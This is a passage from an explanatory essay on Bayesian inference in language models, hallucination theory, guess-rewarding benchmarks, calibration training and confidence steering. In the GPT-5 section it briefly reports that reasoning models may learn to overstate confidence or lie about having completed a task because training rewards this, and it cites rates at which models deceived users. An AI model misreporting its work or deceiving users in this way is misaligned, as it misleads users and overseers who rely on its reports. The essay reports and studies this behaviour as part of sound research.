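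They proved that, given enough examples, such a predictor makes as few errors as possible. The proof requires each example to carry more information about the shared pattern than the model loses at the unnatural joins between examples. It also assumes the model fits its training distribution exactly.

Xie and colleagues then built an artificial language to see whether real networks behave this way. It had five hidden "concepts", each defining a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between hidden states and emits a visible symbol at each step. They trained several networks, including transformers (the type behind most language models), on 1,000 generated documents totaling about 10 million tokens. With 64 examples of ten tokens each, the transformers were 60% to 98% accurate, depending on their size and the vocabulary. In-context learning failed when the training documents all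 came from one concept, which supports the explanation. It also failed on concepts absent from training. The test scored only the most probable answer, so it shows that the networks could identify a concept, but not that their probabilities matched the posterior.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for the posterior inside the network. They also trained small transformers on hidden Markov models. For any sequence of tokens, Bayes' theorem gives a probability for each hidden state, and they call this set of probabilities a belief state. One process had three hidden states, so each belief state is a point in a triangle, and the possible points form a fractal. The researchers fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers in the network's final layer after each input to the correct belief state. The map reproduced the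 fractal with a mean squared error of 0.0004. A map fitted on 20% of the inputs still worked on the other 80%. The pattern disappeared when they shuffled which belief state went with which input.

Shai and colleagues used a second process to test whether the network keeps more information than it needs to predict the next token. The process produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. The first bit doesn't help predict the second, but it is needed to predict the third. The network's internal states distinguished cases that had the same next-token forecast but different belief states. Distances between the correct belief states accounted for 95% of the variation in distances between the network's representations of them, while distances between next-token forecasts accounted for only 31%. This is good evidence against the idea that a network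 trained on next-token prediction learns only what it needs to guess the next word. However, Shai and colleagues point out that they found the belief states without testing whether the network uses them to update. Their processes also had at most five hidden states and a vocabulary of at most three tokens, whereas a modern language model has a vocabulary of more than 50,000.

Agarwal and colleagues made the most direct numerical comparison, using tasks with a known posterior and far too many cases to memorise. In one, each sequence reveals a new secret code that pairs 20 inputs with 20 outputs. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such codes, so a lookup table like Block's would not help. After the model has seen four pairs, 16 outputs remain, and a correct forecast gives each a probability of 1/16, for an entropy of 4 bits. A transformer with 2.7 million parameters (adjustable connection strengths)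 had an average entropy error of 0.003 bits.

In another task, each sequence came from a new hidden Markov model with five states. The prompt described the model's probabilities, and the transformer had to keep track of the hidden state. Its average error in entropy was 0.000075 bits over 20 steps, the length it had trained on, and 0.029 bits over 50 steps. A network of equal size with no mechanism for relating positions in a sequence had an error of about 0.4 bits at both lengths. Different distributions can have the same entropy, so Agarwal and colleagues also compared the full distributions and found close agreement.

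These experiments show that next-token training can produce nearly exact inference. But each network was trained on millions of instances of a single kind of problem, and in the hidden-state task the prompt included the rules. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question whether training on ordinary text produces anything similar.

### How close large models come

The mathematics describes the best possible predictor, but training may not find it. In the same experiments, an older type of network called an LSTM mastered the secret codes but was wrong by 0.41 bits on the hidden-state task, despite being trained with the same loss and the same kind of data. Large language models have a much harder task and can also be far from the optimum. Sutskever himself said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that models generalise dramatically worse than people.

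One way to test large models is to check whether, like every Bayesian forecaster of coin flips, they learn nothing by imagining data. In the two-coin example, the forecast after two heads is 0.8057. Suppose the predictor generates an imaginary third flip from this forecast. With probability 0.8057 the flip is heads, and the next forecast rises to 0.8415. Otherwise the flip is tails, and the next forecast falls to 0.6573. The average of these two forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, is again 0.8057. Statisticians call this the martingale property, and any forecaster for which the order of the flips makes no difference must have it.

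Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, gave this test to Llama 2, Mistral and several versions of GPT from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The models saw 50 coin flips and generated more. Most models passed in sequences of 25 generated flips, with GPT-4 the main exception, but there were more violations in sequences of 100. Most models also failed the test on numbers drawn from a bell curve, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed it on short descriptions of patients' symptoms and diagnoses. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

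That conclusion is right if "Bayesian" means exactly Bayesian. But Falck and colleagues point out that a small chance of drifting off the task at each step adds up over a long run. If a model has a 1% chance of drifting at each flip, it will drift in 22% of runs of 25 flips and 63% of runs of 100. So we can't tell from a failed test how bad a model's forecasts are when it is still attending to the data.

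Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, measured the size of the error by showing two versions of the model Qwen2.5 a run of 256 random symbols and comparing each version's forecast of the next one with the exact Bayesian forecast. With two possible symbols, the extra loss was 0.020 bits for the smaller version and 0.011 for the larger. With four, it was 0.039 and 0.022. For comparison, someone who gives heads a 58% chance on a fair coin has an extra loss of about 0.02 bits.

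Results from shorter runs are more informative, because after 256 symbols almost any sensible method gives the same forecast. After four symbols, a forecast that copied the observed frequencies would give no chance to a symbol that had not yet appeared. Qwen2.5 gave such symbols some probability. With four possible symbols and the forecasts averaged over different orders, the smaller version's forecast was 0.76 bits closer to the Bayesian forecast than to the raw frequencies. Chlon and colleagues also found that the model uses its count of the symbols. When they copied the part of its internal state that encoded the count from one prompt into another, the second prompt's forecast moved most of the way towards the first's. Copying random parts had almost no effect.

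The order of examples still mattered when it shouldn't have. Xie and colleagues had found that a small transformer's accuracy varied by 10 to 40 percentage points when they rearranged the same four examples. Chlon and colleagues traced such effects to the signals that encode each token's position. Small transformers that they trained without these signals gave the same forecast in every order. But a language model can't ignore order altogether, because it has to distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog".

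The effect of this flaw depends on the task. On a multiple-choice exam, shuffling the worked examples typically moved the probability of the right answer by less than two percentage points. Chlon and colleagues also gave models between 3 and 60 passages of evidence for a factual question, in different orders. Averaging the forecasts across the orders raised the probability of each token of the right answer by about 1% for Llama 3.1 and 11% for Qwen2.5. So a model can be close to the ideal on coin flips and still be noticeably influenced by the order of real evidence, even when that order is irrelevant. These experiments don't establish how well current chatbots revise beliefs in conversation, which would have to be tested directly.

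### Predicting text and judging truth

Even a perfect predictor of text would estimate what an author is likely to write, while most users want to know what is true. Suppose that experts describe Napoleon as short in one text out of ten and casual writers do so in eight out of ten. (He was about average height for his time.) If a text is equally likely to be by either kind of author, the best estimate of the probability that it will call him short is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.45. Now suppose the text contains two spelling mistakes, which are four times as likely from a casual writer. The probability that the author is a casual writer rises to 0.8, and the probability that the text will call Napoleon short rises to 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.66. This is correct Bayesian inference about the text, even though spelling mistakes are not evidence about Napoleon's height.

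The log-loss argument guarantees true conditional probabilities only for text. Tracking facts can still help a predictor, because what experts write depends on the facts. In the Napoleon example, the predictor needs to encode both the experts' belief and the casual writers' belief, and which one appears in its output depends on who seems to be writing.

Sutskever gave a partial answer to this on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023, when he rejected the idea that a model trained to predict human text can't surpass human performance. He suggested asking a good enough predictor what a person with great insight and wisdom would do, even if no such person exists. In the Napoleon example, a prompt that clearly came from an expert would lower the forecast of "short" to 0.1. Such prompting works for facts that some group of authors reliably gets right. For a person wiser than any real author, the model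 has to extrapolate. It might do so well, but the mathematics no longer guarantees it, because no training text ever penalised the model for extrapolating badly.

Text can also mislead when every author is honest, because people write about what is worth mentioning. Wu (2026), in *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes*, discusses a 2021 experiment in which text-only models' estimates of the colours of objects matched the frequencies of colours in text more closely than they matched human judgments. Wu argues that a model can predict reports accurately and still misjudge the world they describe, and that updating alone doesn't reveal whether its evidence samples the world or reports about it. A model could correct for this by learning how people choose what to report. Even then, as Kalai and colleagues argue, calibrated prediction makes some factual errors unavoidable.

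### Having a posterior and using it

Wu's main subject is the philosopher David Hume, who asked where the idea of causation comes from. Bayes' theorem describes how confidence in a causal claim should change, but applying it requires already understanding the claim. Wu argues that a full account of causal judgment also has to explain how a learner acquired the idea of a cause and applies it to new cases, and what makes the result a belief rather than just a calculation. A scientist, for example, can work out what a theory predicts while thinking the theory is false. Hume held that the idea of necessity comes from feeling the mind pulled by habit from one event to the next. Wu leaves open whether language models have any such feeling.

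Reasoning under uncertainty doesn't obviously require feeling uncertain. If a system's probabilities fit the evidence and it acts on them sensibly, it can reason under uncertainty, wherever its concepts came from. Wu's point about application is harder to dismiss, as a simple constructed example shows.

Two systems have to learn whether a hidden rule copies or reverses its input, which is either 0 or 1. The rules are equally likely, and a single example reveals which one applies. Both systems update correctly and report the correct posterior when asked. The first uses the posterior to answer new questions and is always right, while the second always copies the input and so is wrong whenever the rule is "reverse". Comparing their reported probabilities with the exact posterior could not tell them apart.

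Language models sometimes fail in a way similar to the second system. Wu cites experiments that trained models on facts linking a name to a description. The models could often answer questions that followed the order of the training sentence, but failed markedly on questions that reversed it. They did better on reversed questions when the fact was in the prompt. Wu notes that the failures alone don't show whether the model had lost the information or merely failed to use it. To find out, researchers would have to check whether the information is still present inside the model, then alter it to see whether the answers change.

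## The view that models are trained to guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the chatbot model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

As with PGGB, the differing answers suggest that the system was guessing. A system that gives a different date each time has probably spread its probability over many dates, which is correct if it has no information, but it should not have answered. If Kalai and colleagues are right that training and testing both encourage such guesses, a confident falsehood does not show that a model lacks information about its own uncertainty.

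### Errors from error-free text

False statements in the training text cause some hallucinations, but Kalai and colleagues show that removing them all would not be enough to stop hallucination. This needs proof because a model can avoid errors in trivial ways, such as always writing "I don't know" or reciting its training documents word for word. Neither model would predict text well in general, which is the aim of pre-training. A perfect predictor would also make no errors, but it would need a prohibitive amount of text.

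The proof compares writing with a simpler task, which is to judge whether a given text is valid. Kalai and colleagues divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. They then imagine a test in which half the items are valid texts, drawn as often as they occur in the training distribution, and half are errors picked uniformly at random. Any language model can take this test if we count a text as accepted when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The theorem is

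error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the probability that the model generates an error, and δ measures a kind of miscalibration.

A model can fail the test by accepting an error. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates any error it accepts with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice that share. It can also fail by rejecting valid texts. Suppose the valid texts it rejects make up 30% of the training distribution, and so 15% of the test. A calibrated model will then generate low-probability texts about 30% of the time. Few of these can be valid, because there are only |V| valid texts and the model generates each rejected one with a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest must be errors, so the error rate is close to 30%, twice the 15%.

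The correction δ is the difference between how often the model generates texts above the threshold and how often the training distribution does. Pre-training tends to make δ small because, if the two frequencies differed, multiplying the probabilities of all texts above the threshold by the same factor and then rescaling all probabilities to sum to one could reduce the training loss. A small δ does not require knowledge, though, since a model that gave every text the same probability would have a δ of zero.

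For example, a model may be asked for a birthday that never appears in its training text. One date is valid and the other 364 are errors. A calibrated model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date, including the right one, and misclassifies half of the test. The theorem gives a minimum error rate of 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%, and the model's actual error rate, 364/365, is also 99.7%.

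Adding admissions of ignorance to the training text does not solve this. Suppose writers say they don't know this kind of birthday 10% of the time and otherwise give a date. A calibrated model that has never seen the date will imitate those proportions and guess 90% of the time. A model that always abstained would make no errors, but its miscalibration, δ, would be 0.9, which is large enough that the bound would no longer require any errors. Kalai and colleagues accept that a model which never hallucinates must be miscalibrated in this sense. A chatbot can abstain much more often than the writers of its training text do and still report accurate probabilities for the answers it gives, so this kind of miscalibration is not a defect in a chatbot.

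The guessing model in this example assigns each date a probability of 1/365, which is correct for a system with no information. But the program then draws one date, and the user reads "15 June" in an ordinary sentence that doesn't mention the 1/365 probability. A system with sensible internal probabilities can therefore still produce confident falsehoods.

### Facts that appear once

To estimate how often this happens, we need to know how many of the facts that people ask about are missing from the training text. Kalai and colleagues adapt Alan Turing's method for estimating the probability of seeing something new. If a birdwatcher records 100 birds and five belong to species recorded only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 5%. This is because, if we removed one of the 100 records at random, its species would be missing from the other 99 only if it had been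 recorded once.

The same calculation works for facts. Kalai and colleagues then use the point that an answer absent from the training data cannot have affected the trained model. It makes no difference to the mathematics if we imagine someone choosing the answer at random after training has finished. No learning method can do better than chance on such answers, whatever its design. With a probability of at least 99%, this gives

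error rate ≥ share of examples seen once − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question and N is the number of training examples. Kalai and colleagues illustrate it with birthdays. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should give wrong answers on at least 20% of them.

The corrections matter when there are few examples. With a billion examples and a δ of zero, the guaranteed minimum error rate in the birthday case is about 19%, but with a million it is only 8%. This minimum can't be raised much, because Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated learner whose error rate is at most about 20%. It memorises every answer it has seen and guesses uniformly on the others unless it abstains.

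The 20% is a share of training examples, not of people. If eight of ten examples give Einstein's birthday and the other two each give a different obscure person's, the share seen once is 20%, even though two of the three people appear only once. The error rate assumes that users ask about people in the same proportions as the training examples, so someone who asks mainly about obscure people should expect more errors.

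The theorem also assumes that each fact is arbitrary, meaning that nothing else in the text helps to predict it. Many real facts are partly predictable from other text. For example, a report of someone's fortieth birthday party on a Saturday in June greatly narrows down their date of birth, and a model capable of inference could use that clue. The bound applies to what remains unpredictable after all such clues are taken into account.

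*Innovation* (2026) explains that an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Vempala in 2024, had no notion of truth. It counted a statement as a fact if the source of the training documents could produce it. A model trained on Wikipedia therefore hallucinated whenever it produced a statement absent from Wikipedia, even if that statement was a correct new proof. The later version avoids this problem by allowing any set of statements to count as errors, including the set of actual falsehoods.

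### Why fluency outruns knowledge

Base models rarely misspell words or leave a bracket unclosed, yet they get birthdays wrong. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) uses pet photographs to explain the difference. Given millions of labelled photographs, an algorithm can learn to tell cats from dogs. If the photographs were labelled with each pet's birthday instead, no algorithm could learn to predict the labels, because birthdays follow no pattern visible in a photograph.

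A rule of spelling or grammar applies to a huge number of sentences, so a model gets many chances to learn it. Facts that many texts repeat, such as the capitals of countries, cause few errors. But a private person's date of death may appear in only one obituary. A model can still write just as well about people it has almost no information on, because the grammar of a sentence is the same whichever date it names.

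A model can learn a grammatical pattern easily only if it can represent that pattern. In the 1980s, the dominant language models were trigram models, which predicted each word from the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", a trigram model uses only "out of", so it can't determine whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. If the two openings are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time. Transformers can use the pronoun at the start of the sentence, so they no longer have this problem.

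Current models also have limitations of this kind. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. It received the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, not as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

The theory has more trouble explaining invented references. Books and articles get mentioned in many places, so few of them should appear only once, yet they have been a prominent source of hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the network may represent titles poorly. That is plausible, but if "a poor model" can explain any error on a common fact, the theory doesn't predict which common facts a model will get wrong. Its prediction about rare, arbitrary facts is more specific, and Kalai and colleagues report that later experiments largely support it.

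### Tests that reward guesses

Post-training could in principle teach models to abstain when they don't know. Many methods reduce hallucinations, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the rest persist partly because of how developers measure progress. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with probability p of being right is expected to score p, while abstaining scores zero, so guessing has the higher expected score whenever the guess has any chance of being right.

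On 1,000 unknown birthdays, a model that guesses will score about 2.7 points on average and give about 997 wrong answers. An otherwise identical model that answers "I don't know" will score zero and rank lower. Developers use these scores to choose data, methods and which version to release, so the scores can influence a model even if nobody trains it on the test questions.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks featured on four prominent leaderboards in June 2025 to see how common this kind of grading is. The benchmarks included graduate-level science questions, competition mathematics, software repairs and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 difficult questions from dozens of fields. Nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade replies to real user requests from 1 to 10. Even there, "I don't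 know" might get a 3 or 4 for failing to help, while a fair answer with factual errors could get a 5 or 6.

Ten benchmarks is a small sample, and the researchers chose them for their influence. Some other tests reward models for not guessing. In one question from a test of social bias, a Christian and a Muslim run from an explosion, and the model is asked who probably planted the bomb. The correct answer is that there is no way to know. Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, which was above 70% for most models at the time, but its main score is accuracy. Kalai and colleagues argue that more tests of hallucination will help little while the best-known benchmarks still reward guessing.

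Models with similar accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, can still differ greatly. OpenAI used it to compare o4-mini with GPT-5-mini, which its documentation lists as o4-mini's successor. Kalai and colleagues later repeated the comparison, once with the plain questions and once with a note that only correct answers would earn credit, so the model should guess if unsure.

| Test | Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
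|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's figures | o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| OpenAI's figures | GPT-5-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| Repeat, plain questions | o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| Repeat, plain questions | GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| Repeat, told to guess | o4-mini | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| Repeat, told to guess | GPT-5-mini | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

On the plain questions, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it made more than three times as many errors in the repeat. With one point deducted for each error, o4-mini would score −56 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini −5. Both scores are worse than the zero a model would get by always abstaining.

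In the last row, GPT-5-mini seems to have abstained mostly on questions it would have got wrong. When it was allowed to abstain, 43% of its answers were right. When told to guess, it answered about 62 more questions in every 100 but got only about six more right. If its accuracy on the questions it was already answering stayed about the same, only around 9% of the extra answers were right. A model that abstained at random would have been about as accurate on the extra questions as on the others. So GPT-5-mini had some usable information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but whether it used that information depended on the instructions.

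### Stating the cost of an error

Kalai and colleagues want developers to put the scoring rule in the question itself, which they call an open rubric. Suppose a right answer earns one point, abstaining earns nothing and a wrong answer costs L points. An answer with a probability p of being right has an expected score of

p − (1 − p)L

This is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). Answering is therefore worthwhile above 50% confidence if the penalty is 1, above 75% if it is 3 and above 90% if it is 9. With no penalty, the threshold is zero and the model should always guess. A test can create the same incentives by giving partial credit for abstaining. If "I don't know" earns 0.75 points and a wrong answer earns nothing, answering again makes sense only above 75% confidence.

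The SAT, an American university admissions test, used to penalize wrong answers, and several Indian entrance exams have done so too. In its report on Claude Opus 4.6, the AI company Anthropic used a "net score" that subtracts a point for each error. Kalai and colleagues add that the person or model taking the test should know the penalty. If the penalty is hidden, a cautious model scores better under one scoring rule and a bold one under another, and neither approach is wrong. If the question states the penalty, one model can be best at every threshold by adjusting how often it answers. They tried this on four leading models, which abstained more often as the stated threshold rose.

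Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the proposal has a practical weakness, because people who ask a chatbot about a medicine or an elevator almost never specify a penalty for a wrong answer. A model could follow stated penalties perfectly and still be unable to estimate how serious an error would be when no penalty is stated. The proposal also allows only three outcomes, right, wrong and no answer, which leaves no room for a useful hedge such as "probably 1987, but check".

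### Changing the behaviour with training

If incentives cause much of the guessing, changing how developers train a model should change how often it guesses. An early sign came in 2023, when OpenAI compared GPT-4's token confidence on multiple-choice questions before and after reinforcement learning. The pre-trained model was well calibrated, and the post-trained one was clearly less so. The questions required a choice between A, B, C and D, so learning to abstain can't explain the change. But the comparison covers one old model and one kind of confidence, and it doesn't identify which part of post-training made calibration worse.

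OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) reports a more direct test of whether models answer when they lack the necessary information. Researchers took questions about images from the CharXiv benchmark and deleted the images. The reasoning model o3 still gave confident answers 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. OpenAI wrote that reasoning models may learn to be overconfident, or to lie about having completed a task, because that can earn a high reward in training.

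The improvement did not last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published four months later, reports that GPT-5.1 attempted an answer about 34% of the time on a modified version of the test. GPT-5.2 did so 54% of the time when the formatting instructions were lenient and 88.8% when they were strict. A strict instruction, such as to output only an integer, leaves no room to mention that the image is missing. OpenAI concluded that the model prioritized following the instructions over abstaining.

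Training more likely changed what models did about a missing image than whether they noticed it, since they are unlikely to have learned to notice one in August and largely lost the ability by December. The strict format made no difference to GPT-5.1 but raised GPT-5.2's rate by 35 percentage points, which also suggests a change in priorities. OpenAI's estimate of how often its models deceived users in ordinary traffic fell from 7.7% for GPT-5.1 to 1.6% for GPT-5.2, so a model can improve overall while getting worse at admitting that something is missing. These comparisons are not controlled experiments, because successive models differ in many ways. A missing image is also an unusually easy case, because the model can tell from the prompt alone that it can't answer.

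Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, ran a controlled experiment. They started from one small base model, Qwen2.5-7B, and compared two rewards for reinforcement learning. The ordinary reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The other also required the model to state its confidence q and subtracted the Brier score:

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward works out as p² − (q − p)². The model does best by stating q = p, and then by choosing the answer with the highest p. So it has no reason to sacrifice accuracy for calibration.

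Not every proper scoring rule has this property. If the logarithmic score replaced the Brier score, a model that reported 50% confidence in an answer with a 50% chance of being right would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. It could raise this to zero by giving an answer that was certain to be wrong and reporting 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues therefore require a scoring rule with bounded penalties.

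They trained the models on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. To create uncertainty, they removed one relevant paragraph from a third of the questions and both from another third. They also tested the trained models on six other sets of questions, covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | HotpotQA AUROC | Calibration error on other tasks | AUROC on other tasks |
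|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Reward with Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The right-or-wrong reward made calibration worse on the other tasks. Calibration improved on HotpotQA, but only because the model became more accurate. The model was right 63% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.37, the same as if it had claimed certainty on every question. The Brier reward nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA with almost no loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar tasks, it halved the calibration error, which remained large.

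Another measurement from this experiment supports the idea that models have more information than their stated confidence reflects. On HotpotQA, the stated confidence of the model trained on the right-or-wrong reward separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.50. Its token confidence was much too high on average, but it separated the same answers better, with an AUROC of 0.72.

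Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, used this kind of information as a training target. They sampled several answers to each question from a version of the same small model and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. They used questions with known answers to convert this spread into a probability of error, then rewarded the model for stating a similar probability. On trivia and general-knowledge questions, calibration error fell from 42% to 7.2%, compared with 15.7% for a model rewarded with the Brier score alone. On school mathematics problems, which were not in the training data, the error was 3.15%, compared with 33.28% for the Brier-score model.

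That last gap is striking, but the two models separated right answers from wrong ones equally well on the mathematics problems, with an AUROC of 0.67 each. The Brier-trained model's error was in its overall level of confidence. Jenane and colleagues tested only one modest-sized model and one unfamiliar task, so the advantage may not hold elsewhere. Neither experiment establishes whether training teaches a model to use a signal of its own uncertainty or only to recognise the kinds of question that are usually hard.

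### What incentives leave unexplained

The theorem about rare facts covers only base models. Kalai and colleagues say that other systems need not hallucinate. For example, a program could answer some questions with a database and a calculator, reply "I don't know" to everything else, and never hallucinate. So the theorem can explain where confident falsehoods come from, but the separate argument about tests is needed to explain why they persist in chatbots.

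That argument is right about benchmark scores, but developers don't have to train models to maximize them. They choose their own rewards in post-training, and OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it was slightly less accurate on SimpleQA than the model it replaced. Leaderboards do put pressure on developers, but nobody has measured how much of the hallucination in current chatbots that pressure causes.

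Right-or-wrong grading also explains guessing better than it explains confidence. A multiple-choice test scores only the letter chosen, and a typical grader of short answers could accept "I'm not sure, but possibly 15 June" if the date is right. With Damani and colleagues' right-or-wrong reward, the expected reward is p, the probability that the answer is right, whatever confidence the model states. The reward therefore neither discourages nor favours certainty. The assured tone must come partly from somewhere else, such as the style of the training text or the preferences of human raters.

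The most important limit is that better incentives only help a model that can distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose a right answer earns one point and an error loses three. Yona and colleagues' model is right on 60 of 100 questions and equally sure of every answer. Answering everything scores 60 − 120 = −60, so the best it can do is abstain on all 100 and score zero, which avoids errors but makes it useless. If it could identify the 40 wrong answers and abstain only on those, it would score 60 under the same rule.

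OpenAI argues that recognizing one's limits can be easier than answering correctly. For example, a small model that can't read Māori can answer "I don't know" to a question in Māori. That is true, but this case is easy, like the missing image. A model that can read some Māori has to identify which of its translations are likely to be wrong, and if it can't, a penalty for errors won't help it much.

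## Whether models can tell what they know

GPT-5-mini abstained mostly on questions it would have got wrong. If language models only automated language, nothing inside them should indicate which of their answers to trust. The abstentions fit better with the view that training teaches models to guess, in which case such a signal could exist but often go unused. But abstentions alone don't show what kind of information a model has about its own errors, or how widely that information applies.

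In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic had a model propose an answer and then asked it for the probability that the answer was true. The results were encouraging. Larger models were also well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions in the right format. The researchers then trained models to predict, before proposing an answer, whether they would know it. The predicted probability rose, as it should, when the prompt contained a relevant source or a hint, but it was poorly calibrated on new kinds of tasks.

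### Familiar names

Recognising a name may help a model tell whether it knows an answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku comes to answer or decline a factual question. The paper looks for features, which are patterns of activity inside the network that correspond to recognisable concepts. One group of features promotes replies such as "I can't answer that" and is active by default when a user asks a question. A second group becomes active when the prompt contains a familiar name, and suppresses the first.

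The model answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, because the familiar name switches off its refusal. It declines to answer the same question about Michael Batkin, an unknown name. When the researchers artificially activated the familiar-name features during the Batkin question, the model made up an answer.

The mechanism fails when the model recognizes a name but lacks the particular fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. A familiar name is only a rough sign that the model has the fact, so the mechanism should work well for unknown people and badly for those who are moderately well known. The researchers traced only a few prompts in one model, using a simplified copy of the network that captures only part of its computation.

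### From confidence to abstention

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested more broadly whether models use an internal sense of confidence when they decline to answer. The researchers converted 1,000 SimpleQA questions to multiple choice, with one right answer and three wrong ones of varying plausibility. They mainly tested GPT-4o, but also Gemma 3 27B, a DeepSeek model with 671 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 80 billion. All four are well behind today's best models, and none wrote out its reasoning in the experiment.

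In the first phase, the models had to choose one of the four options. The researchers recorded the token confidence of each choice and rescaled it, using a separate set of questions, to match how often the model was right. They also used a separate prompt to ask the models how confident they were.

The second phase repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o answered 30.0% correctly and 13.4% incorrectly, and abstained on the other 56.6%. Kumaran and colleagues then compared possible predictors of these abstentions. Token confidence from the first phase had an effect about ten times as large as that of the question's difficulty, how easily a Wikipedia search found relevant text, or any feature of the wording. So GPT-4o was not simply declining questions that sounded hard. It was as likely to abstain as to answer when its confidence was about 77%.

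The other predictors were weak, so an effect ten times as large as theirs could still be small. Confidence alone scored only 0.11 on a scale where 1 would mean perfect prediction, so most of the variation in GPT-4o's abstentions had some other source. The prompt may account for part of it. It contained a false warning that some questions might have no right answer, and added that it was "better to be safe than sorry".

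The abstentions also did little to remove errors. GPT-4o was right on 63.7% of the questions when it had to answer all of them, and on 69.1% of those it chose to answer. If its underlying choices stayed the same, about 60% of the answers it withheld would have been right. DeepSeek abstained on 82% of the questions and raised its accuracy from 67.7% to 76.7%, so roughly two-thirds of its withheld answers would have been right. GPT-5-mini's abstentions on the original SimpleQA questions were much more selective. It is a newer model, and the open-ended format makes lucky guesses rare.

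GPT-4o's token confidence seems to have been better at identifying errors than its decisions were. On the questions the researchers used for rescaling, token confidence had an AUROC of 0.90, so a program that withheld the answers with the lowest token confidence should have removed many more errors than GPT-4o did. This supports the idea that models have information they don't fully use, but the size of the gap is uncertain. For Gemma, the same paper gives an AUROC of 0.81 in one place and 0.62 in another.

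### Changing the signal

A correlation between confidence and abstention could arise without one causing the other, so in the third phase the researchers changed the confidence signal directly. They used steering, which adds a chosen pattern to a network's internal activity while it runs. They selected 25 of Gemma's correct answers in which the chosen option was far more probable than abstaining and 25 in which the two probabilities were close. Subtracting the second group's average activity from the first's gave a "high confidence" pattern, and reversing its sign gave a "low confidence" one.

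On 500 other questions, Gemma abstained about 28% of the time without steering, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. Steering changed the model's internal activity by at most 6% of its usual size, yet it could turn a model that often abstained into one that answered almost every question.

In a statistical breakdown, shifts in probability between the four answers and the option to abstain accounted for 67% of the effect, and a change in how the model turned confidence into a decision accounted for 26%. The 67% figure is less informative than it looks. Gemma always gave its most probable response in this experiment, so it abstained exactly when the abstain option had the highest probability. A pattern built from the gap between answering and abstaining should change that gap, and therefore the decision.

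In *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's internal signs of confidence affect whether it reconsiders an answer. They used three open reasoning models of 32 billion parameters, which often reach an answer, write "Wait" or "Hmm" and go back over the problem. The researchers interrupted the models after such answers, asked for their confidence on a scale from 0 to 9, and used the replies to find a pattern in the models' internal activity that separated high from low confidence. They did not use information about whether the model went on to reconsider. Adding the pattern to the models' activity made a word like "Wait" 22 to 34 percentage points less likely to come next, and subtracting it made such a word 36 to 42 points more likely.

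In the reverse experiment, a pattern built from the difference between final answers and ones the model went on to reconsider had only a small effect on stated confidence, so the confidence pattern is unlikely to be just a switch for stopping. Together, the two steering experiments are good evidence that models have an internal state that works like confidence, in that it affects both the confidence they report and whether they commit to an answer.

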